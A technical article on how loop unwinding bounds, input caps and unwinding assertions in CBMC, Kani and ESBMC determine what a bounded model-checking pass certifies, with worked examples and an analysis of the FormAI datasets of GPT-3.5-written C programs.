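# Loop Bounds in Bounded Model Checking and What a Pass Certifies About AI-Written Code

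## How a bounded check works and what it leaves out

Bounded model checking searches a program for errors without running it. The checker unrolls the program's loops a limited number of times and translates the result into a logical formula. A general-purpose program called a solver then looks for values that make the formula true. Any such values describe an input on which the program goes wrong. If none exist, the program passes, but only for runs that stay within the loop limit.

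Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999) proposed bounded model checking in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, when the usual model checkers could handle hundreds of state variables but ran out of memory on larger systems. Clarke and Kroening (2003), in *ANSI-C Bounded Model Checker User Manual*, described an early version of CBMC, which applies the method to C programs. ESBMC also checks C, and Kani checks Rust. Researchers now run such tools on code written by language models. *The FormAI Dataset* (2023), for example, used ESBMC to label C programs written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as vulnerable or not "within a given bound k". The value of a pass depends on what that bound excludes.

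### From source code to a formula

Diffblue's *CProver manual*, the current documentation of CBMC, teaches the method on a binary search. The function takes a number x and looks for it in an array `a` of 16 integers that runs from largest to smallest. At every step it halves the range that could still contain x. In outline:

```
low = 0, high = 16
while low < high:
    middle = low + half of (high - low), rounded down
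    if a[middle] is below x:   high = middle
    if a[middle] is above x:   low = middle + 1
    if they are equal:         return middle
return -1
```

The *property* is the condition that must never fail. In the manual's run, the property is that every access to `a` uses an index from 0 to 15, and CBMC inserts the necessary checks itself. The run does not check whether the function finds x, so a version that immediately returned -1 would also pass. Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *CBMC*, give an extreme case in which CBMC reports "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" for an absolute-value function with no property to check. When they switch on the overflow check, CBMC finds that the function fails on the most negative integer.

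The *harness*, which CBMC generates here, is the small piece of code that creates the inputs, states the assumptions and calls the function. It makes x a *symbolic input*, a value the solver can set freely. The solver can also set the 16 array elements freely because the function never initialises them. With 32-bit integers, these 17 unknowns total 544 bits, so a single formula covers 2^544 combinations, too many to test one by one.

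A harness can also use assumptions to narrow the inputs, but if the assumptions contradict one another, no input remains and every property passes. To test for this, Clarke and Kroening recommend replacing the property with "false" and seeing whether the checker still produces a *counterexample*, meaning concrete input values and an execution that violate the property.

Kroening and colleagues describe the route from code to formula. CBMC reduces all control flow to conditional jumps, adds the checks, unrolls the loops and then gives a variable a new name at every assignment, so that an equation never confuses an old value with a new one. Leaving out the early return, the first iteration of the search becomes:

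```
low1  = 0
high1 = 16
mid1  = low1 + ((high1 - low1) >> 1)
high2 = (a[mid1] < x) ? mid1     : high1
low2  = (a[mid1] > x) ? mid1 + 1 : low1
```

(`>> 1` halves a number and rounds down, and `c ? p : q` means p if c holds and q otherwise.) CBMC then represents each integer as 32 true-or-false unknowns and each addition as the logic of an adder circuit, as *How does CBMC work?*, a page of a guide for CBMC users, explains. It adds the negated property to these equations, in this case that `mid1` lies outside 0 to 15. Any solution, translated back into values for the program's variables, is a counterexample.

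The general form does not depend on C. Write I(s) for "s is an initial state", T(s, s′) for "the program can step from s to s′" and P(s) for "the property holds in s". The check for k steps is whether this formula has a solution:

```
I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀,s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁,sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ ¬P(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))
```

A bounded check looks for an execution that starts in a legitimate state, takes k steps that the program allows, and violates the property at some point along the way. Some checkers test only the last state and raise k one step at a time, as *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025) describes for hardware. CBMC unrolls straight to a chosen limit, usually measured in loop iterations rather than single steps. From here on, k is the *unwinding bound*, the number of copies of the loop body.

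### Unrolling the loop by hand

A finite formula has no room for a loop, so copies of the body must take its place. A `while` loop does the same as an `if` that contains one copy of the body followed by the loop again. Apply that rewriting twice to the binary search, with BODY standing for the three-way comparison and the line above it, and the result is:

```
low = 0; high = 16;
if (low < high) {
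    BODY
    if (low < high) {
        BODY
        END
    }
}
return -1;
```

END marks the place where the rest of the loop stood. Something has to go there, and there are two candidates.

With `assume(!(low < high))`, the checker assumes that the loop has stopped. A run that violates an assumption ends there and counts as free of error. Any search that needs a third iteration therefore ends at this point, and the checker does not examine its later iterations or the code after the loop. Checks earlier in the run still apply because, as Kroening and colleagues stress, an assumption has no effect on what came before it.

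Even a small loss can matter. If the search has four copies of the loop body instead of two, its first four probes can reach every element except `a[0]`, which only a fifth probe reads. In a sorted array, the check then leaves out exactly the searches for a value larger than `a[1]`. It would miss a fault in the handling of `a[0]`, although it covers 15 of the 16 positions.

*2LS for Program Analysis* (2023), a chapter on a related tool, calls an unwinding limit an under-approximation of the states a program can reach. The checker examines some of the program's real behaviour and nothing the program cannot do. A counterexample is therefore genuine at any limit k, provided the harness admits only inputs that can occur, but a pass can miss bugs in behaviour the checker did not examine.

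The alternative is to put `assert(!(low < high))` in the same place. This check, called an *unwinding assertion*, makes the checker search for a run that would continue past the k-th iteration and report one if it exists. A failure shows that the bound was too small, but it is not evidence of a fault in the program. Any run of more than k iterations would reach the assertion with the loop condition still true and violate it. If the solver establishes that no run violates the assertion, then every run that the harness allows leaves the loop within k iterations. The loop therefore terminates on all of these runs, and the unrolled program has the same runs as the original.

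### How many iterations the search needs

Let w be the number of elements still in play, `high - low`. The probe sits w/2 places above `low`, rounded down. Moving left keeps w/2 elements, rounded down, and moving right keeps the others minus the probe itself, which is never more. The longest search therefore moves left every time, as it does when x exceeds every element:

| Iteration | low | high | middle | Elements left afterwards |
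|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The check needs at least five copies, so k = 5. The manual, however, sets `--unwind` to 6 in its command and states that every lower value makes the unwinding assertion fail. Clarke and Kroening's 2003 manual gives 5 for the same function, with the same remark about lower values.

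The two manuals use the same program but count its loop unwindings differently. *What is loop unwinding?*, from the users' guide, explains that CBMC now counts how often the program evaluates the loop condition. That is one more than the number of passes through the body, because the condition is false on the last evaluation. The University of Edinburgh's *FV* lab sheet on CBMC also gives 6 as the smallest value that works.

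The documentation is still inconsistent about what a bound counts. Diffblue's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* illustrates a bound of five with five copies of the loop body, but specifies a limit of 101 for a loop of 100 iterations. The companion tool goto-instrument still counts copies of the body. Anyone who reuses a bound from one tool or manual in another can end up one iteration short, and an unwinding assertion exposes the error.

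A forum question, *cbmc toy example*, includes output from the same search at `--unwind 4`. The array checks visible in that output succeed, but the unwinding assertion fails. Without that assertion, the person asking would have seen only successes.

With a bound of 6, everything passes. The result holds for every x, since x was an unknown, and for all possible contents of the array, sorted or not. It covers only arrays of 16 elements, because the formula fixed both the array's length and the starting value of `high` at 16. A search over 17 to 31 elements also takes at most five iterations, but this run did not check arrays of those lengths.

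### Three separate limits

The unwinding bound limits how far the checker follows an execution. The array length is a different kind of limit, an *input-size bound*. The binary search function sets this bound in its own code, but more often the harness sets it. An unwinding assertion cannot show that an input-size bound is too small, because the checker tests the assertion only on inputs that the harness allows.

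A bound on loop iterations can have the same effect as a bound on input size. *Loop unwinding*, a tutorial on CBMC, fills an array of unknown length with zeros and then checks the contents. The check passes when loops are cut off after ten iterations, but fails when the tutorial adds unwinding assertions, because the array might have eleven elements. *Simple proofs* adds an assumption to the harness that the length is below 11, and everything then passes, including the unwinding assertions. The first and last runs examine the same zero-filled arrays, those of up to ten elements, so the assumption adds no coverage. It does make the restriction explicit in the harness, where a reader can find it.

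Time and memory set the remaining limit. If CBMC is told to unroll the unknown-length program without a bound, it continues until it exhausts the machine's resources or the loop counter wraps around. If the checker stops for lack of time or memory, the result is *inconclusive*. It has produced neither a proof nor a counterexample, and the program has not passed. This limit also affects the other two. Each further copy of the loop body enlarges the formula, and *What is loop unwinding?* warns that a single extra copy of a large body may make an acceptable running time impractical. A small k or a short array may therefore have been chosen to suit the machine more than from any judgement about where errors lie.

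### What each kind of pass covers

| Result | What the checker has established | Executions covered | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated pass | No violation; longer runs dropped out unchecked | Those that the harness allows and that leave every loop within k iterations | k = 4: all searches except those that reach `a[0]` |
| Complete pass | No violation, and every unwinding assertion holds | All that the harness allows | k = 5: every x and all contents, for 16 elements |
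| Unbounded proof | The property holds however often the loops run | Every input size and iteration count that the specification allows | Every x, all contents and every length |

The difference between the second and third rows is easy to overlook. *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers* (2024) lists unwinding assertions and k-induction, a method that extends a bounded check to all iterations, among the ways to prove a program safe "for any k". The phrase is correct for unwinding assertions, because once no run continues past iteration five, raising the bound to six or six hundred adds nothing. But "any k" means any unwinding bound with the same harness, not any array length.

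To cover those, the proof cannot depend on a fixed number of iterations. Diffblue's *Loop Contracts* gives such a proof for a binary search over a buffer of any size, using a condition that holds before the loop and that each iteration preserves.

CBMC can report "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" both when a run has no unwinding assertions and when it has them and they all hold, so the message alone does not distinguish the two cases. Diffblue's *background concepts*, written for CBMC's developers, cautions that the message is meaningful only together with the bounds used.

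## One program checked with CBMC, Kani and ESBMC

The binary search had no out-of-bounds access for CBMC to find. A function with a known fault makes it easier to see which settings expose an error and which let it through:

```
void fill(unsigned n) {
    unsigned char buf[16];
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++)
        buf[i] = 0;
}
```

The function sets the first n bytes of a 16-byte buffer to zero. Valid indices run from 0 to 15, so the 17th iteration, where i is 16, writes past the end. This happens exactly when n is greater than 16.

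The harness gives `n` any value up to a cap and then calls `fill`. CBMC sets the cap with `__CPROVER_assume(n <= CAP)` and ESBMC with `__ESBMC_assume(n <= CAP)`. Kani needs the function in Rust, with `kani::any()` for the value and `kani::assume` for the cap. Rust checks the index at run time and panics (stops with an error) instead of writing out of bounds. Kani reports a reachable panic as a failure, so the fault counts as a failure in all three tools. Caps of 8 and 16 exclude every call that triggers the fault, and a cap of 20 allows four of them, with `n` from 17 to 20.

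### Why the bound has to be 17

CBMC's `--unwind K` counts evaluations of the loop condition, so a loop that runs 16 times needs a bound of 17. *What is loop unwinding?* shows the equations that CBMC builds for a small loop at `--unwind 2`, and they contain two increments. The formula therefore contains K copies of the loop body, and CBMC checks the K-th copy for errors. But a run that finishes the K-th copy reaches the limit before it can evaluate the condition again. CBMC then reports a failed unwinding assertion, or drops the run if unwinding assertions are off, even if the next evaluation would have ended the loop.

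This also explains why *Loop unwinding* says that `--unwind 11` unwinds a loop ten times. With that bound, a run can complete at most ten iterations and still reach the code after the loop. For `fill`, 17 is the smallest bound that reaches the bad write and also the smallest that gives a complete pass when n is at most 16.

Kani hands its programs to CBMC and follows the same rule. Kani's reference page *Attributes* shows a loop over three elements that fails at a bound of 3 and passes at 4. Kani's tutorial *Loops, unwinding, and bounds* uses a program that closely resembles `fill`, with a ten-byte buffer and an error in the 11th iteration. At a bound of 10, Kani reports only the unwinding assertion failure, and at 11 it reports the out-of-bounds index. The tutorial adds that `break` or `continue` inside a loop can raise the necessary bound by two or three, so a loop of ten iterations may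 need a bound of 13.

ESBMC's convention has to be inferred from the examples on its documentation page, *An Efficient SMT-based Bounded Model Checker*. The page draws the unwinding assertion after k copies of the loop body, but its sample counterexample at `--unwind 3`, for a loop that counts x down to zero, lists the starting value and only two decrements before the assertion fails, which fits a count of three evaluations. A log on the same page, for k = 2, also matches CBMC's line for line, with iteration 1 unwound and iteration 2 not unwound. The table below therefore applies CBMC's rule to ESBMC. If ESBMC counted completed iterations instead, only the rows in which the bound equals the cap would change.

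The CBMC users' guide shows how to avoid adding the extra one by hand. The harness assumes `length < LENGTH`, and the build file uses the same `LENGTH` as the bound. With `LENGTH` at 17, n goes up to 16 and the bound is 17. Changing `<` to `<=` later makes the unwinding assertion fail.

### Verdicts at each cap and bound

The following verdicts come from applying the documented rules to `fill`, not from running the tools. They assume that array index checking is on and that the loop in `fill` is the only one in the program.

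| Cap on n | Bound | Unwinding assertions on | Unwinding assertions off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | Failure: unwinding assertion | Truncated pass |
| 8 | 9 | Complete pass | Pass, completeness not checked |
| 16 | 9 | Failure: unwinding assertion | Truncated pass |
| 16 | 16 | Failure: unwinding assertion | Truncated pass |
| 16 | 17 | Complete pass | Pass, completeness not checked |
| 20 | 9 | Failure: unwinding assertion | Truncated pass, bad write missed |
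| 20 | 16 | Failure: unwinding assertion | Truncated pass, bad write missed |
| 20 | 17 | Failure: out-of-bounds write | Failure: out-of-bounds write |
| 20 | 21 | Failure: out-of-bounds write | Failure: out-of-bounds write |

Raising the bound from 16 to 17 turns a failure into a complete pass when the cap is 16 and the assertions are on, but turns a pass into a genuine counterexample when the cap is 20 and the assertions are off.

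The function gets a complete pass with n capped at 8 or 16, but it can write out of bounds for larger n. If every caller guarantees that n is at most 16, the cap states a real condition of use and the pass is correct. If someone chose 8 to make the check faster, the same verdict is misleading because the cap excluded the inputs that cause the out-of-bounds write.

Kani's `kani::cover` macro, described in its *Getting started*, can make the cap visible by checking whether a condition can ever hold at a given line. With `kani::cover!(i == 16)` just before the write and a sufficient bound, Kani should report "satisfied" at a cap of 20 and "unsatisfiable" at 16. "Unsatisfiable" means that no run in this harness reaches the 17th write.

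The tools also differ in what they report about the other properties when an unwinding assertion fails. Kani marks them "undetermined". Its tutorial example, run with a deliberately low bound, ends with one failed check and 66 undetermined ones. According to an older ESBMC page, the same failure is a sign that the property holds up to the bound. That inference can be wrong if a violation of any property satisfies the formula, as in the general form of the method. The solver may then return a run that violates the unwinding assertion even though another input violates a real property earlier. Ruling this out requires a separate check of the real properties.

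### CBMC: options and a default that changed

`--unwind` sets one bound for every loop. `--unwindset fill.0:17` overrides it for the first loop of `fill` only, and `--show-loops` lists the loop names to use with `--unwindset`. Without `--unwind` or `--unwindset`, CBMC keeps unrolling a loop until it can simplify the loop condition to "false". In an example from Diffblue, a loop counts up to 100 but may stop early, and CBMC finds the end without a bound because the counter has a known value at each step. The loop condition in `fill` compares i with n, which is unknown. Assuming that n is at most 16 does not make the comparison constant, so the user has to supply a bound.

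`--depth` limits the number of instructions along a path, regardless of the number of loop iterations. CBMC counts instructions in its internal control-flow graph, so it is hard to tell from the source what depth reaches the 17th write. The unwinding assertion is also unreliable here, because a run may hit the depth limit before it reaches the assertion. A pass under `--depth` is therefore best read as truncated, even with unwinding assertions on.

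With `--partial-loops`, CBMC lets a run that reaches the unwinding bound continue past the loop as if the loop had ended, instead of dropping or reporting the run. Diffblue offers the option for programs in which a very long loop comes before the code of interest and doesn't affect it. The option can produce *spurious* counterexamples, which are traces that no real execution follows. Suppose `fill` checks `i == n` after the loop. With a bound of 8 and a cap of 20, CBMC can leave the loop at i = 8 while n is 20 and report a violation, although the real loop never stops there. If unwinding assertions are also on, the trace shows a violated unwinding assertion too. Diffblue's rule is that a counterexample without such a violation is not caused by the short bound.

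CBMC's default for unwinding assertions has changed at least once, and probably twice. Clarke and Kroening's 2003 manual describes CBMC as checking by default that loops are unrolled far enough. An undated DePaul University slide, *CBMC Algorithm*, is consistent with that default. It uses `--no-unwinding-assertions` to turn the assertions off and shows three copies of a loop body followed by `assume(false)`. In the releases just before version 6, the assertions were off unless users added `--unwinding-assertions`, which *What is loop unwinding?* tells readers to do on every run.

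CBMC's *CHANGELOG* records that version 6.0.0 enabled a set of checks by default, including unwinding assertions, and added the flag `--no-unwinding-assertions`. The same release turned unwinding assertions on by default in goto-instrument and in JBMC, the sister tool for Java. CBMC's manual page, by Kroening and colleagues, lists the full set as the standard checks, which also include checks on array bounds, pointers, division by zero and signed overflow.

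For `fill`, the bounds check matters even more than the unwinding assertion. Before version 6.0, `cbmc --unwind 21 fill.c` has no property to check, so it passes at a cap of 20 even though the formula includes the bad write. In version 6, the same command finds the error. The flag `--no-standard-checks` restores the old behaviour, so a user who adds it to silence an unrelated overflow warning also loses the bounds check and the unwinding assertions.

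CBMC's documentation is out of date. Diffblue's page on unwinding, modified in February 2026, still describes unwinding assertions as optional, and the manual page that describes the 6.0 defaults has "5.59.0" in its footer. The installed program is a better guide. According to Diffblue, it prints a warning when a user sets a loop bound without unwinding assertions or turns on `--partial-loops`, but a script that reads only the last line of the output will miss the warning.

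### Kani: automatic unwinding and the cap on inputs

Kani first tries to unroll every loop to its end without a bound. This works for the three-element loop, where the length is fixed in the code. But without a bound, Kani never returns a result for the tutorial's ten-byte counterpart of `fill`, even though the harness limits the length to ten. To finish without a bound, the unwinder must be able to work out a constant number of iterations, and according to the tutorial, few loops allow this.

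The attribute `#[kani::unwind(17)]` above the harness turns off automatic unwinding and applies the bound to all loops. The `--default-unwind` option, set on the command line or in the project's configuration file, does the same for every harness without its own bound. The tutorial suggests 1 as a possible default. Almost any loop then fails its unwinding assertion, so the run ends and the author has to choose a real bound. The CBMC starter kit, a template for new CBMC projects, also starts with a bound of 1 and always keeps unwinding assertions on.

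"All loops" includes some that the programmer never wrote. Kani's *Working with CBMC* lists three for the ten-byte example: the visible one, one from Rust's standard library, and one that Kani generates to fill the array with its starting value. If the installed version generates such a loop for a 16-byte buffer, that loop alone needs a bound of 17. The table's complete pass at a cap of 8 and a bound of 9 would then become a failure, for a reason unrelated to n. Setting separate bounds for each loop avoids this, and a user can do so by passing CBMC's `--unwindset` through Kani with `--cbmc-args`. However, the loop labels contain names that the Rust compiler generates, which are likely to change between versions.

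The tutorial recommends capping the input size, guessing a loop bound, and raising the bound until the unwinding assertion stops failing. If the check becomes too slow, it recommends lowering the cap. On the tutorial author's machine, the ten-byte example takes about 3.8 seconds with the cap raised to 100, but other harnesses scale badly at five iterations. The tutorial calls parsers a weak spot because they often behave strangely only on inputs longer than 10 to 20 characters.

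The procedure finds the bad write in `fill` at a bound of 17 when the cap is 20. With a cap of 8, it stops at 9 and reports success. Its last step can therefore hide the bug. An author who starts with a cap of 20, finds the check slow and lowers the cap to 12 has followed the advice correctly, but the check no longer finds the bad write.

When a run fails, Kani's message lists two options, raising the unwinding value or disabling the unwinding assertions. In the row with a cap of 20 and a bound of 16, raising the value reveals the bug, while disabling the assertions produces a pass that hides it.

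A check may give no answer even when the loop bound is correct. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) checks a function that computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. It gives 93 as the loop's maximum number of iterations, and so sets the bound to 94. The check had not finished after an hour, so the result is inconclusive. Changing the integer type would require a new bound.

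Kani can also generate harnesses itself. According to Kani's *Automatic Harness Generation*, the experimental `autoharness` command finds functions whose arguments it can generate and calls each with arbitrary values. For `fill`, that means any n, so no cap can hide the error. But the user cannot set an unwinding bound for an automatic harness, so Kani may hang on a loop unless it has a loop contract, which replaces the unrolling. The documentation advises excluding such functions or setting a time limit. Both leave the function without a verdict, so a count of "successfully verified functions" is of little use without a list of those that were excluded or timed out.

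Unwinding assertions can also fail when the bound is higher than the loop needs. In Kani issue 2164, the GitHub user celinval reported a loop written to run exactly twice, with a bound of 10. By the counting rule a bound of 3 should have been enough, but version 0.20 reported a failed unwinding assertion. The user found the problem while investigating how Kani handles `Option::ok_or()`, a function in Rust's standard library. This kind of error rejects a correct program rather than accepting a faulty one, so it is safe in that respect. But a script that counts every "VERIFICATION FAILED" as a bug in the code would record a false one, and the author could not tell from the source what to repair.

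### ESBMC: the same success line in several modes

With a fixed bound, ESBMC works much as CBMC does. `--unwind 17` limits all loops, and ESBMC adds an unwinding assertion after each one unless `--no-unwinding-assertions` is set. These assertions can cause a failure even when the program's own check holds. In the documentation's counting-down loop, the final check that x is zero holds for every starting value, but at `--unwind 3` ESBMC reports a failure and gives a counterexample with a starting value above three million.

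ESBMC's *Constructs* describes a pragma that sets the bound for a single loop in the source code. Placing `#pragma unroll 17` before the loop in `fill` has the same effect as `--unwindset` with that loop's number, but the pragma stays with the loop when later edits shift the numbering. Without a count, the pragma makes ESBMC unroll the loop fully, whatever `--unwind` specifies. A reader who sees only the command line would then have the wrong bound for that loop.

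Other modes raise the bound automatically, one step at a time, to a default maximum of 50. `--falsification` looks only for bugs. At each step it replaces the unwinding assertions with assumptions, so it can never prove a program correct. Run on `fill` with no cap, it should find the bad write at a bound of 17. With a 64-byte buffer, the first bad write would come in the 65th iteration, so the default search would stop at 50 without finding it.

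With `--incremental-bmc`, ESBMC searches for a counterexample at each bound and, if it finds none, tests the unwinding assertions alone. If none of them can fail, every loop has ended and the success is a complete pass. For `fill` with a cap of 16, that should happen at bound 17. Separating the two checks also removes the ambiguity described above, because ESBMC has already ruled out real errors at that bound before it tests whether the loops have ended.

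Like CBMC, ESBMC can report different kinds of pass in the same words. In its documentation, the example of an ordinary run ends with "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL", while the k-induction example adds a second line, "Solution found by the inductive step (k = 2)". That proof succeeded at depth 2, but it isn't limited to two iterations. For failures, a sample from ESBMC adds "Bug found (k = 1)". A results table that keeps only the first line of each message loses the information that distinguishes the modes.

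### What a grader has to record

A *grader* is the person or system that sets the bounds, runs the checker and decides which programs pass. For someone else to obtain the same verdict on `fill`, the grader's record has to fix everything that moved a result above. For the cap of 16 it could look like this:

```
tool        CBMC 6.1.0, 64-bit target
command     cbmc fill.c --unwindset fill.0:17
checks      standard checks on, unwinding assertions on
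loops       fill.0: 17 (evaluations of the condition)
input cap   n <= 16, set in the harness; buffer of 16 bytes
time limit  one hour
```

The record starts with the CBMC version because the version determines the defaults. On CBMC 6.1.0, the command above runs the bounds check and the unwinding assertion without extra flags, but on a 5.x release the same command would run neither. Listing which checks were on keeps the record clear if the defaults change again. The target belongs in the record too, because CBMC uses the integer sizes of the machine it runs on unless the user specifies another target.

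The grader needs to record the bound for each loop, including library and generated loops, and how the tool counts iterations. Loop labels in Kani and loop numbers in ESBMC are unreliable ways to identify a loop, so the grader should also record each loop's file and line. Bounds set in the source, such as with `#[kani::unwind]` or ESBMC's pragma, do not appear in the command, so the grader has to keep the exact harness and program text.

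A report of the pass should also state why the input is capped, because the harness is the same whatever the reason. A pass with n capped at 16 justifies using `fill` without further tests if every caller checks that n is at most 16, but not if the cap was chosen because 20 took too long.

The solver and time limit matter mainly for runs that do not finish. Kani's *Attributes* page names CaDiCaL as the default solver but says the default may vary between versions, and Delmas and colleagues name MiniSat. A check that ends within the hour with one solver may time out with another, so the grader may have an inconclusive result where a colleague has a pass.

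## The FormAI datasets: AI-written C programs labelled at one loop iteration, then without a limit

Choosing and recording a bound for every loop is feasible for one function, but not for a hundred thousand programs. For *The FormAI Dataset*, six researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo write 112,000 C programs and ran ESBMC on all of them with an unwinding bound of 1. ESBMC found violations in 57,389 programs (51.24%). Five of the six later built a second dataset, FormAI-v2, without the loop limit. In the paper on it, *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) explain why a pass in the original dataset could mislead.

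### One iteration and thirty seconds

Each prompt combined one of 200 tasks, such as a QR code reader or a scientific calculator, with one of 100 styles, such as "excited" or "mathematical", and asked for at least 50 lines. The researchers kept only programs that the GNU C compiler accepted. The programs average 79 lines and run on their own, so nobody had to write a harness, and no harness capped the inputs. The command was the same for every file:

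```
esbmc filename.c --unwind 1 --overflow --multi-property --timeout 30
```

`--overflow` adds checks for arithmetic overflow, `--multi-property` makes ESBMC look for every violation instead of stopping at one, and `--timeout 30` ends the run after 30 seconds.

Programs that passed were labelled "NOT VULNERABLE up to bound k". The authors chose this wording to prevent misreading, and they state that "up to bound k" could be dropped only if verification succeeded with no limit on unwinding or time. But the label does not give the value of k, so users have to find it in the paper. On the dataset's download page, *FormAI Dataset*, Tihanyi (2023) promises no false negatives "up to a certain bound", which is a weak promise when the bound is 1.

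The 51.24% figure is a share of all the programs, but ESBMC classified only 106,139 of them, because some did not compile with Clang and others crashed the checker. Of those classified, 54% failed. The paper does not report how many passed, only a combined total of 48,749 for programs that passed or timed out.

Tihanyi and colleagues describe what went wrong with the passes. If a violation first occurs at k = 2, a check at k = 1 "simply returns Verification Success, giving a false impression". A short loop shows how this happens:

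```
unsigned char buf[2];
unsigned a = 0, b = 7, t;
for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    buf[a] = 0;
    t = a; a = b; b = t;
}
```

Here n can be any 32-bit value. The loop swaps a and b after each write, so the first iteration writes to `buf[0]` and the next one to `buf[7]`, outside the two-byte buffer. At k = 1, the formula contains only the first write, which is within bounds.

With a bound of 1, ESBMC may also fail to check the code after a loop. It appears from its logs to count evaluations of the loop condition. If so, at k = 1 it checks that code only for runs that skip the loop. In a program that begins with a loop that fills a table, it would leave most of the code unchecked.

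Unwinding assertions should have exposed this. The command does not turn them off, and according to ESBMC's *Usage*, a loop with too low a bound fails its unwinding assertion. Yet neither FormAI paper lists unwinding assertions as a violation type, and Tihanyi and colleagues say that such programs passed. The labelling must have suppressed or ignored those failures, so the passes are truncated.

### Incremental checking and k-induction on one loop

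For FormAI-v2, ESBMC starts with a loop bound of k = 1 and raises k until it finds a violation, proves the program safe or runs out of time, so nobody had to choose a bound in advance. In *incremental bounded model checking* (ESBMC's `--incremental-bmc` mode), it proves a program safe by showing that no run can continue past the current bound.

On the loop above, incremental checking finds the write to `buf[7]` at k = 2. Correcting the starting value of b to 1 makes the loop alternate between `buf[0]` and `buf[1]`. If n is at most 10, the check then finds no violation and proves at k = 11 that every run has left the loop. If n can be any 32-bit value, the longest run evaluates the loop condition 2^32 times, and the time limit ends the check long before k gets that high.

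k-induction can prove the corrected loop safe for every n. ESBMC's *Verification Algorithms* describes three checks that the tool makes at each k:

- The *base case* starts from the program's real initial values and searches the first k iterations for a violation.
- The *forward condition* starts from the same values and tests whether any run could continue past the bound. If none can, k has reached the *completeness threshold*, a bound large enough that a pass there implies a pass at every larger bound.
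- The *inductive step* forgets how the loop began. It gives every variable that the loop changes an arbitrary value, assumes that the property held for k − 1 iterations and searches for a violation in the next.

A violation in the base case is a bug. If the base case finds none, success in either of the other two checks proves the property. With I, T and P as before, and end(s) for "the program has left its loops in s", each check asks whether a formula has a solution:

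```
base case:          I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁,s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁,sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))
forward condition:  I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁,s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁,sₖ) ∧ ¬end(sₖ)
inductive step:     P(s₁) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(s₁,s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁,sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)
```

The inductive step contains no I, so it covers k consecutive iterations anywhere in the life of the loop. For the corrected loop, the property P is that a is 0 or 1 at every write. Working through the three checks by hand gives:

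| k | Base case | Forward condition | Inductive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No violation | Fails, the loop can continue | Fails: nothing is assumed, so a can be 7 |
| 2 | No violation | Fails, the loop can continue | Fails: a is 0 or 1, but b can be 7 and becomes the next index |
| 3 | No violation | Fails, the loop can continue | Succeeds: two valid writes force both a and b to be 0 or 1, and the third write reuses the first index |

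The failures at k = 1 and k = 2 start from states such as b = 7 that the corrected program never reaches, so they show that the assumptions are still too weak, not that the program has a bug. At k = 3 the proof is complete, and it holds for all values of n although ESBMC never unrolled more than three iterations.

The inductive step ignores the starting value of b, so it would also succeed at k = 3 for the faulty version. ESBMC therefore requires the base case first, which catches the fault at k = 2. ESBMC's own papers do not all count k the same way. *Counterexample-Guided k-Induction Verification for Fast Bug Detection* (2017) assumes the property in k states and checks the next one, so by its count the proof above succeeds at k = 2.

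The inductive step cannot prove some loops because assuming the property held in earlier iterations, however many, does not exclude the unreachable states. The forward condition can still prove these loops if they end soon enough. *Model Checking C Programs with Loops via k-Induction and Invariants* (2015) reports that the forward condition proved some programs that were hard for the inductive step. CBMC has no k-induction, according to a comparison in *ESBMC*, a 2026 survey by Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior. Lucas Cordeiro is ESBMC's lead developer.

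### A thousand programs under 23 settings

Before labelling FormAI-v2, Tihanyi and colleagues ran ESBMC on 1,000 randomly chosen programs under 23 combinations of bound, mode and time limit. A selection, with the run of the final command added at the end:

| Setting | Time limit | Passed | Failed | Unknown | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 s | 487 | 323 | 177 | 13 |
| k = 2 | 1 s | 404 | 205 | 377 | 14 |
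| k = 10 | 1 s | 224 | 79 | 684 | 13 |
| k-induction | 1 s | 474 | 336 | 177 | 13 |
| k = 1 | 100 s | 536 | 421 | 30 | 13 |
| k-induction | 100 s | 486 | 468 | 33 | 13 |
| k = 1 | 1,000 s | 538 | 428 | 21 | 13 |
| k = 2 | 1,000 s | 505 | 407 | 70 | 18 |
| k = 3 | 1,000 s | 495 | 390 | 94 | 21 |
| k-induction | 300 s | 471 | 491 | 25 | 13 |
| k-induction, final command | 500 s | 416 | 519 | 65 (unknown and error together) | |

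"Unknown" means that ESBMC ran out of time, so the result is inconclusive.

With k fixed at 1, extra time mostly resolves unknowns. They fall from 177 at one second to 30 at 100 seconds, and both passes and failures rise. Increasing the time to 1,000 seconds changes the verdict on only a handful of programs.

With a one-second time limit, raising the bound from 1 to 10 cuts the passes from 487 to 224 and the failures from 323 to 79. A violation within one iteration is still there when the formula covers ten, so the missing failures are not false alarms that the deeper search ruled out. The larger formula takes longer to build and solve, and ESBMC ran out of time on 684 programs.

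The pass rate for the same 1,000 programs in these runs depends heavily on how timeouts are counted. As a share of all the programs, passes fall from 49% at k = 1 to 22% at k = 10. As a share of the programs with a verdict, they rise from 60% to 74%. If a grader accepts every program without a counterexample, the rate rises from 66% to 91%.

Even with a limit of 1,000 seconds, raising k from 1 to 3 reduces the number of failing programs found from 428 to 390, again because of timeouts and a few errors. But the total number of violations rises from 1,529 to 1,620, so the deeper search did find faults that a single iteration hides.

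Comparing k = 1 with k-induction at the same time limit helps isolate the effect of the bound. At one second, both leave 177 programs unknown and 13 with errors, but k-induction has 13 fewer passes and 13 more failures. The simplest explanation is that 13 programs moved from pass to fail. At 100 seconds, k-induction has 50 fewer passes and 47 more failures.

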